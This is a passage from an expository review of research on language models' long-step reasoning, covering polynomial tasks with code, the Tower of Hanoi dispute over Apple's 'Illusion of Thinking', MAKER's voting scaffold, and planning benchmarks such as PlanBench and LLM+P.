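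Neither stage is difficult, but the first becomes long. With 127 known terms, about half are on in each example, so the solver has to evaluate roughly 2,000 terms. To prevent shortcuts, Koplow and colleagues also drew the terms at random, so the earlier ones don't help predict the next. They chose inputs for which each term is 1 about half the time, so that without the known terms the outputs look almost like coin flips. In simulations with 31 or more known terms, only a solver that used both the full list of terms and the examples could do the task.

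They then tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort, with and without the means to run code:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

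Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. Counting them as failures gives 88% at 255 terms, compared with 1% without code. All the attempts without code at 127 and 255 terms finished, so technical faults don't explain the low scores. The researchers tested only three lengths, so it is unclear where between 15 and 127 terms accuracy begins to collapse.

Smaller models failed on shorter problems. Without code, the versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion parameters did about as well as guessing once problems reached 31 terms. With code, the versions trained to reason stayed accurate on much longer problems, while the others improved but still became less accurate as the number of terms grew.

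### Keeping the program but not running it

Code might help for reasons other than the calculation. Writing a program could lead the model to a better method, and seeing the output lets it revise its answer. To separate these effects, Koplow and colleagues let the two Qwen3 reasoning models solve a problem with 31 known terms by running code. They then gave each model new examples for the next term and told it that it could no longer run code. The working program and its output were still in the prompt, and the model could revise its first answer up to three times.

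Accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The smaller model got 0.2% right at first and 0% after its revisions, while the larger one stayed at 0.4%. Even with a correct program and several chances to revise, the models needed something to execute the program.

These models found a working procedure and could express it exactly, but they could not follow it through hundreds of steps in their own text. Long multiplication poses the same difficulty, except that here the model had shown it could write the procedure. Extra text does not explain the advantage of code, because at 31 terms the models used similar numbers of tokens with and without code, and the larger model often used fewer with it.

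The evidence is weaker for the leading models because Koplow and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with Sol or Opus. The experiment also used problems long enough that the small models were already close to guessing without code. A program in the prompt might still help on shorter problems, where a model can complete most of the steps.

The collapse fits a limit on long calculation better than the paper's interpretation, a limit on reasoning about problems unlike those in training. The polynomials with 15 known terms were just as random and unfamiliar as the longer ones, yet Sol solved all ten without code. Going from 15 to 127 terms changed the amount of calculation. A person with pencil and paper would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 2,000 evaluations, though few would conclude from this that the person could not reason about the problem.

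### When the correct number is not enough

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) found that giving a model the correct result of a calculation often does not fix its answer, which suggests that execution is not the only obstacle. In the study, four reasoning models predicted what short Python programs would output and were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. Computation errors were the most common mistake, including wrong sums and miscounts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 96 items in a list of 100.

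For a sample of these errors, the researchers found where the model's reasoning had gone wrong, wrote a line of Python for the calculation it had missed, and ran it. They then gave the model the correct part of its earlier reasoning and the Python result, and asked it to continue to a new answer. Errors fell from 439 to 181, which the paper reports as a 58% reduction. All four models improved by similar proportions.

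Some errors remained because the model did not use the number it had received. In other cases it had also misread a loop or a condition, so one correct value could not fix the answer. Sometimes it made a new mistake after receiving the right result.

The 58% figure is a poor estimate of how well these models would do with their own tool. The researchers had already located each error, which a model working alone would have to do itself. But a model with an interpreter could run the entire program and read the output. Some answers might also have been right on a second try without help. The study still shows that when a model's reasoning contains a wrong calculation, it may contain other errors too.

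### Analogies in an altered alphabet

Counting was also central to a dispute about analogies. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on several kinds of analogy, including this one.

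Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 that the models might be relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. They shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. People still did well, but GPT models' scores dropped. They concluded that the models lacked people's general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered that the altered problems also required counting. With a shuffled alphabet, a model can't rely on having learned in training that "m" follows "l". It has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models were known to count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

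This reply convincingly explains many of the failures. Code can find the letter two places after another, but it would have been of little use if GPT-4 had not recognised that the analogy calls for a move of two places. Lewis and Mitchell's result still stands, however, because the people in their experiment managed the shuffled alphabets without running code and the models they tested did not. As with multiplication in base 7, the models without tools were less reliable when applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar sequence.

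## Do reasoning models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi?

The Tower of Hanoi, like long multiplication, tests whether a model can repeat a simple procedure many times without a mistake. The puzzle starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

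A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The n − 1 discs above the largest have to move to the spare peg before it can move, then move back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take 1,048,575.

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs but failed completely with more. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the finding, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which repeated part of the study. Critics replied that the tests were at fault.

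### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules. They chose four:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty square, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
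| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks in stacks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The main comparison tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 against its ordinary model V3. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller reasoning model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size. No model could run code. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary. A single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

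On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 boat trips. It typically made its first mistake around the fourth trip. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

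Two other results suggested that the collapse wasn't only due to the puzzles getting harder. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote shorter ones, although most were far from the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less computation than working one out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have limits in exact computation and fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

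The second result is less surprising given the algorithms in the prompts. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the standard recursive procedure, which had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so it added little new information. The Checker Jumping prompt contained a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, but does not specify which move is right. Carrying out this search by hand takes more steps than the solution itself. The failures still show that the models could not reliably execute a long procedure in text, much as the small Qwen models tested by Koplow and colleagues could not carry out a working program that was already in their prompt.

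### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. Lawsen wrote that the model Claude Opus had done most of the writing, and that he would have listed it as first author if the preprint site had allowed it.

9to5Mac (2025) presented the comment as a serious critique. Lawsen later wrote, in a post quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that he had intended it as "obvious satire". Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, seized on the admission in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calling the comment an "error-ridden joke" and saying that the facts did not support the people citing it.

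The first version of Lawsen's paper contained two errors. It assumed that a model had to write out the entire list of moves again at each step of its reasoning. The text required would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would run out at about seven discs, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models do not work this way. The first version also gave a count of 5 tokens per move, but its formulas used 10. Lawsen corrected both mistakes in a revision and conceded that most models failed well before they reached the token limit. 9to5Mac's summary still described models running into their limits at about eight discs.

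Kellogg noted that this joke still described real problems with Apple's study. The joke's arguments about length and about impossible puzzles are easy to check.

### How long the answers had to be

The revised comment counts about 10 tokens for each move. At that rate, one complete list of moves takes up the following share of the 64,000 tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the budget |
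|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The token budget therefore had room for one full list of moves for puzzles of up to 12 discs. The true limit was probably a little lower, because the prompt told models to include the full list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list once while reasoning and again as its answer would run out of tokens at 12 discs but not at 11. With eight discs, there was room for 25 lists. The budget made the largest puzzles impossible, but it cannot explain failures at eight or nine discs.

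The original study had gone up to 20 discs, where a full list of moves would be more than 160 times the budget. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues say they removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs. They also note that the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten discs, and around move 40 or 50 with eight. A model that had only run out of space would have produced a correct but incomplete list.

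Lawsen's revised argument was that models ended their answers early on their own. He quotes a Tower of Hanoi output posted by a social media user, in which the model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This could explain some unfinished answers and perhaps part of the drop in reasoning length. But it doesn't explain illegal moves, and one screenshot doesn't show how often models stopped early in Apple's tests.

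Compounding mistakes, as in long multiplication, are a better candidate explanation. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time would solve the five-disc puzzle 86% of the time, seven discs 53%, eight discs 28%, nine discs 8% and ten discs less than 1%. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

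However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs, yet failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move were equally likely to be wrong, the first mistake should not come earlier in a bigger puzzle. More discs seem to make each move harder, perhaps because the model has more positions to track.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether choosing tokens at random caused the failures, since a long answer gives many opportunities for an unlucky pick. When they had DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles. With random choice, it had solved 18.2% of them and first failed completely at nine discs. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but compounding mistakes remain a possible cause because the most probable token can still be wrong.

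### Puzzles that nobody could solve

The strongest point in Lawsen's comment was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs of actors and agents, and a three-person boat for more. With a three-person boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. The simulator marked every answer to these impossible puzzles as a failure, so those zero scores are not evidence about the models' abilities.

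Lawsen also wrote that models received zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable, but he gives no example of a model doing so. The objection doesn't depend on this claim, because unsolvable puzzles are invalid test items.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple presented their study at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2025. The main text of the conference version still gives the boat size as three for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but they added an appendix responding to their critics. There they say they now concentrate on puzzles with fewer than six pairs, because from six pairs on, a boat for four becomes the right size and changes the structure of the puzzle. This understates the problem, since they had scored models on puzzles that are impossible to solve with a boat for three.

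They also say that the correction leaves their finding intact, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward. This is a fair defence, since the puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat can be solved in 11 trips, which take up little of a 64,000-token budget. Still, the impossible puzzles made the failure look more extensive than the evidence allowed.

Not every reasoning model of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble with the small puzzles that used a two-person boat. It also reliably solved puzzles with a four-person boat, including one with 100 pairs, which takes about 200 trips. It did worst on puzzles with a three-person boat and four or, especially, five pairs.

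The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the solution repeats one simple pattern. In a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the safety rule is never broken. Each round trip delivers one pair, and after 98 round trips the last two pairs cross, for a total of 197 crossings. The model has to notice this pattern and then keep its place in a long list of moves. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, the solution is much shorter, but few sequences of moves work and the pairs have to be split up.

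Gemini's long list is still useful evidence about length. A model that can write nearly 200 correct boat trips, naming the passengers each time, is not failing at a 255-move Tower of Hanoi simply because the answer is long. In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues mistakenly describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions, although they say when stating the rules that these have none. This mistake doesn't affect their results, because they tested no such puzzles.

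Lawsen raised a similar complaint about Blocks World. He quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any correct sequence. Finding the shortest is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instruction may have spent effort on something that earned no credit. He did not test whether a different instruction would have raised the scores.

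### Asking for a few moves at a time

If the length of the answer were the main obstacle, splitting the Tower of Hanoi into stages should remove it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each call, the model received the current position of the discs and had to give only the next few moves. The next call continued from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for every size from three to ten discs.

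The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, close to where the models in Apple's study had failed. No single answer was long, so the result is strong evidence against output length as the explanation. It also shows that breaking up a task is not enough by itself, since a mistake at any stage still ruins the attempt.

The staged version adds its own difficulty. A model that writes the whole solution in one go can follow its plan from start to finish, but in the staged version it has to work out in every call, from the position alone, how much of the plan is done. This may have caused some of the failures.

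A second arrangement, in which two copies of the model took turns proposing the next few moves after seeing each other's, did worse. The pair began to struggle at four discs. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal, and used a great many tokens. The model could solve four discs, which need only 15 moves, far more reliably on its own, so the scaffold created this weakness.

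Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, divided up the answer in another way. Their models could write part of a solution, leave notes about the current state on a scratchpad, and continue in a new call, up to five times. They tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen 3, with and without a long chain of thought. All four models scored zero on puzzles with nine or more discs, with or without the scratchpad. The moves for nine discs take about 5,110 tokens, which would have fitted into a single answer from any of the models.

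The scratchpad was more useful in Blocks World. With 11 blocks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 of 5 with a direct prompt and 4 of 5 with the scratchpad. The notes may have helped it keep track of the stacks, but the scratchpad prompt also contained three worked examples that the direct prompt lacked, so the cause is uncertain.

### The same puzzles with Python

A model that writes a program to print the moves avoids both a long answer and mistakes in carrying out the procedure itself. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable figures.

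Song and colleagues did this more systematically, with five runs for each model and puzzle size. In one set-up, the model wrote Python code and an interpreter ran it. In another, the model wrote pseudocode and then had to trace through it in text, without an interpreter. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Set-up | Hanoi, 7 discs | Hanoi, 9 discs | Hanoi, 13 discs | Blocks World, 11 blocks | Checker Jumping, 3 per side |
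|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Scratchpad | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pseudocode, no interpreter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Python, with interpreter | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With a Python interpreter, all four models solved the Tower of Hanoi every time, up to the largest size tested, 13 discs. Without the interpreter, pseudocode did not help at nine discs or more. The improvement came from the interpreter, as it did in the polynomial experiment by Koplow and colleagues.

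These successes are weak evidence that a model can work out a solution. Song and colleagues themselves describe the Tower of Hanoi as a beginner's programming exercise, so the models could probably write the code from memory. The same few lines work for any number of discs, so writing a program for 13 is no harder than writing one for three. Apple's researchers had ruled out tools partly because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. They consider tools valuable when the code is unknown and a model has to reason its way to it.

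Blocks World separated the models better. With Python, the two reasoning models solved every puzzle, while ordinary DeepSeek-V3 solved 1 of 5 at every size and ordinary Qwen 3 solved 2 of 5. A model benefits from an interpreter only if it can write a correct program. But each model's score is identical at all six sizes, which suggests that each program worked either at every size or at none. The results may therefore be closer to five independent trials per model than thirty.

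With Python, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4 of 5 on River Crossing at every size, including 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, which is hard to believe. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but if they did, the puzzles at those four sizes have no solution and a correct checker would have rejected every answer. Either the boat was larger than the paper indicates or the checker accepted illegal crossings. Without knowing which, we can't count these runs as successes.

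No model solved Checker Jumping at any size in any set-up, and the researchers concluded that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools. These zeros are suspicious because, with three checkers on each side, the puzzle has seven squares and only 140 possible arrangements. A short program can search them all almost instantly, and writing one takes no special insight into the puzzle. It would be odd for DeepSeek-R1 to write working programs for Blocks World but never for Checker Jumping. An error in the prompt, or a mismatch between the answer format and the grading program, seems at least as likely as a real limit, although the published scores alone can't settle the question.

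### One move per call, decided by votes

In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system called MAKER and used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves without error. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. A scaffold divided the task as far as possible by asking the model for only one move per call. The model ran no code for the puzzle.

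For each move, the scaffold sends the model the same question several times and counts the answers as votes. It stops when one answer leads every other by k votes, then uses the resulting position for the next move. If an answer is malformed or unusually long, the scaffold discards it and sends the question again. Meyerson and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the model is confused, so even a readable move in one is less likely to be right.

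Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two contain the same number of votes, but the first has k more correct ones, so the second is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The same factor holds for every such pair, so the vote picks the correct move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For a puzzle with s moves, the chance that every vote comes out right is

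(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.999 and s = 1,048,575, the value of k makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead, k | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | About 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 | About 35% |
| 3 | About 0.001 | About 99.9% |

The extra computation is modest by comparison. When nearly every answer is correct, three votes are usually enough to reach a lead of three, so the whole puzzle needs a little over three million short calls. Raising the required lead, k, by one vote makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely. Going from 3 to 4 would therefore let the method handle ten more discs at about the same reliability, though the number of calls would grow with the number of moves.

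The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some position, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. With p = 0.4 at one position and k = 3, the vote would pick the right move there about 23% of the time, so the chance of a perfect solution could be no higher than that. Meyerson and colleagues' success suggests that GPT-4.1 mini had no such position among the million it was given, at least with their prompt.

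Their prompt also supplied the strategy. It told the model to alternate between moving the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move with another disc. Given this rule, the last move and the current position, the model never had to plan ahead or track its place in a recursive procedure. This rule is easier to follow than the algorithm Apple's researchers supplied, and it probably explains much of the contrast with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to find its next few moves without such a rule and failed at eight discs. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle about 77% of the time, even without voting.

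MAKER therefore tests execution rather than discovery. It refutes the idea that errors must accumulate until a language model fails at any sufficiently long task, a conclusion some readers had drawn from both the Apple study and earlier work on multiplication by Dziri and colleagues. The million correct moves don't show whether a model could find the rule for itself, or find one for a puzzle whose solution isn't standard textbook material.

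## Can language models plan?

The scaffold that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi told the model how to choose each move. In a planning task, the solver has to work out the sequence of moves for itself. Planning is an old field of AI research with standard problems, a regular competition, and specialised programs, called classical planners, that search for solutions. Claims about language models are easier to test here than in most fields because a program can check every answer.

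A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are currently true, such as "the red block is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Let s₀ be the initial state, and let sᵢ be the result of applying action aᵢ to sᵢ₋₁. The plan a₁, …, a_N is valid if the preconditions of every aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and the goal holds in s_N.

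The most common test is Blocksworld, and Apple's researchers included a version of it in their puzzle study. A hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds x | All three preconditions |
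| Put down x | Hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | Hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | Both preconditions |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds x, y is clear | All three preconditions |

Suppose a yellow block is on top of a red one, with a blue block next to them on the table. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. It is tempting to free the red block and put it straight onto the blue one, which achieves half the goal. But then the blue block is no longer clear, so the hand can't move it onto the yellow one. A plan that works builds the stack from the bottom:

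1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put down yellow.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

A validator is a program that checks such plans. It starts from the facts of the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions are true, the validator updates the facts. Otherwise it rejects the plan and reports which precondition failed. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met. It would accept the first four actions of the tempting plan and then reject "pick up blue". Most researchers in this debate use a validator called VAL.

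Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. In Blocksworld, three blocks can form 13 different arrangements, five can form 501, and ten can form about 59 million. But a solver can always find a plan without searching, by putting every block on the table and then building each goal stack from the bottom up. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

### Blocksworld with disguised names

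*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain. It came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which became the best-known critic of claims that language models can plan. The Blocksworld set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks, and the prompt explains the actions and rules in English. In an updated version of the study, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 tasks when given one solved example. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), 50 people each tried one task from the same set, and 39 succeeded.

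The 2023 study also disguised the tasks. In one version, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty became "harmony". Another used random strings of letters and digits. The rules stayed the same, so a classical planner would do equally well on every version. GPT-4 solved this many of the 600 tasks:

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
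|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example with written reasoning | 214 | 54 | Not tested |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 solved ordinary tasks, when it did, by matching familiar patterns, since a model that reasoned about the rules should do as well when the names change. The comparison with people doesn't support this conclusion, because the 50 participants saw only ordinary names, and misleading names would probably have confused some of them too. A later experiment by the same group is better evidence. When the prompt explained how to translate the misleading names back into the ordinary ones, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks.

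GPT-4 also had trouble with simpler parts of planning. One *PlanBench* task gave it a sequence of legal actions and required it to predict how the blocks would be arranged afterwards. It was right 31.8% of the time. Checking a plan requires the same skill, so GPT-4 couldn't reliably check its own plans.

Many of GPT-4's plans were also missing necessary steps. Valmeekam and colleagues rescored its Blocksworld plans, ignoring each action's preconditions and any facts the action makes false. Under this rule, a plan fails only if there is a block that it never puts where the goal requires. About 39% of the plans still failed.

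The critics also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 other tasks, which raised the share of test tasks it solved from 1% to about 20%. They described this effect as limited, though it is a large improvement for so little training.

### Teaching a method in the prompt

Since Blocksworld has a simple method, a prompt that demonstrates the method might be enough. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tried this on an especially easy form of the task, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to add blocks in the right order. The examples in the prompts showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, while the 261 test tasks required stacks of 3 to 20. These are the scores for prompts of increasing specificity:

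| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Worked reasoning that suits any planning task | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| The general Blocksworld method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| A method for this easy form only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The two methods greatly improved the results, but accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the examples rather than learning a procedure from them. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers from the same model, lowered the scores.

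The paper's figures don't support its further claim that only the narrowest prompt came close to the best result. The general method was eight points behind with GPT-4 and clearly ahead with Claude 3 Opus. It applies to every Blocksworld task, so writing it once would not take much human labour.

Compounding mistakes could also explain why taller stacks were harder. To test this, the researchers used arithmetic expressions in which every step involves two one-digit numbers and gives a one-digit result. There are only 118 such steps, and all five models tested got every one right in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo, the model used for the full task, still failed on longer expressions, so the researchers ruled out compounding mistakes. This shows that the individual calculations were not the problem, but a model simplifying a long expression also has to find the right pair of brackets and copy everything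 else correctly, and mistakes in either could compound.

They got better results on the coin task that Kojima and colleagues had used. Given the worked examples from Wei and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on problems of up to four steps, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until 31 steps. Keeping track of one coin takes far less bookkeeping than evaluating an expression full of brackets.

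The prompts the critics tried therefore reduced failures on small tasks but did not eliminate them. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that AoT+, an extension of the Algorithm-of-Thoughts prompting method, beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without any outside program. If that result holds up, some of the older failures came from the prompt as well as the model.

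### A planner behind the model

Instead of teaching the model to plan, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, left the planning to a classical planner. Such programs read tasks in a formal notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which uses two files. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The method works as follows:

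1. A human expert writes the domain file, once for each type of task.
2. GPT-4 receives a problem in English, together with one example of an English description and its problem file.
3. GPT-4 writes the new problem file.
4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
5. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

The researchers tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the share for which each method found a valid plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

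| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Grippers (robots carry objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Barman (a robot mixes cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Storage (hoists move crates into a depot) | 25% | 85% |
| Tyreworld (a robot changes flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |
| Termes (robots build towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile (robots paint floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |

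Without the example in the second step, the combined system solved nothing in any domain. In one attempt, GPT-4 left out the fact that a block was on the table and invented its own name for the empty hand. A planner can't use a problem file with such mistakes. The combined system therefore tests whether GPT-4 can translate a description exactly, not whether GPT-4 can plan, since GPT-4 never chooses an action.

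### Generate and check

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model does more than translate. It proposes a plan, and outside programs check it. If a checker finds a fault, the scaffold adds it to a new prompt and asks for another plan. The loop ends when every checker accepts a plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Any plan that passes is correct, provided the checkers are, but the system can solve a task only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan.

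The 2023 study had already tested such a loop. In each domain, the researchers took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks and 35 of the delivery tasks, usually after three or four rounds. If those 50 Blocksworld tasks were typical of its failures, the loop would have raised its overall Blocksworld success rate from 34% to about 88%. With misleading names, however, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 tasks.

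An outside checker matters because models of that time were bad at checking their own work. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its results got worse when it also checked its own solutions, because it sometimes rejected correct colourings and ended up giving a wrong one.

GPT-4's faulty plans could also help a classical planner. When a planner called LPG started from a GPT-4 plan and repaired it, the search took an average of 8.9 steps in Blocksworld, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. This advantage over the empty plan disappeared when the names were disguised. Both remedies therefore worked best when GPT-4 could use the ordinary meaning of the words.

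### The first reasoning models

Models without a trained chain of thought made slow progress. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them, including GPT-4o, on 160 tasks. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a valid plan for about 17% of the tasks, while a classical planner solved 86%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so they were already an older generation when the paper appeared.

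OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better than earlier models. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within about a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. The best earlier model in their comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks, and no earlier model had reached 5% on those with misleading names.

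The critics accepted that this was a dramatic improvement, but added harder tests. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Of 100 impossible Blocksworld tasks, it recognised 27 as impossible and gave a full but invalid plan for 54.

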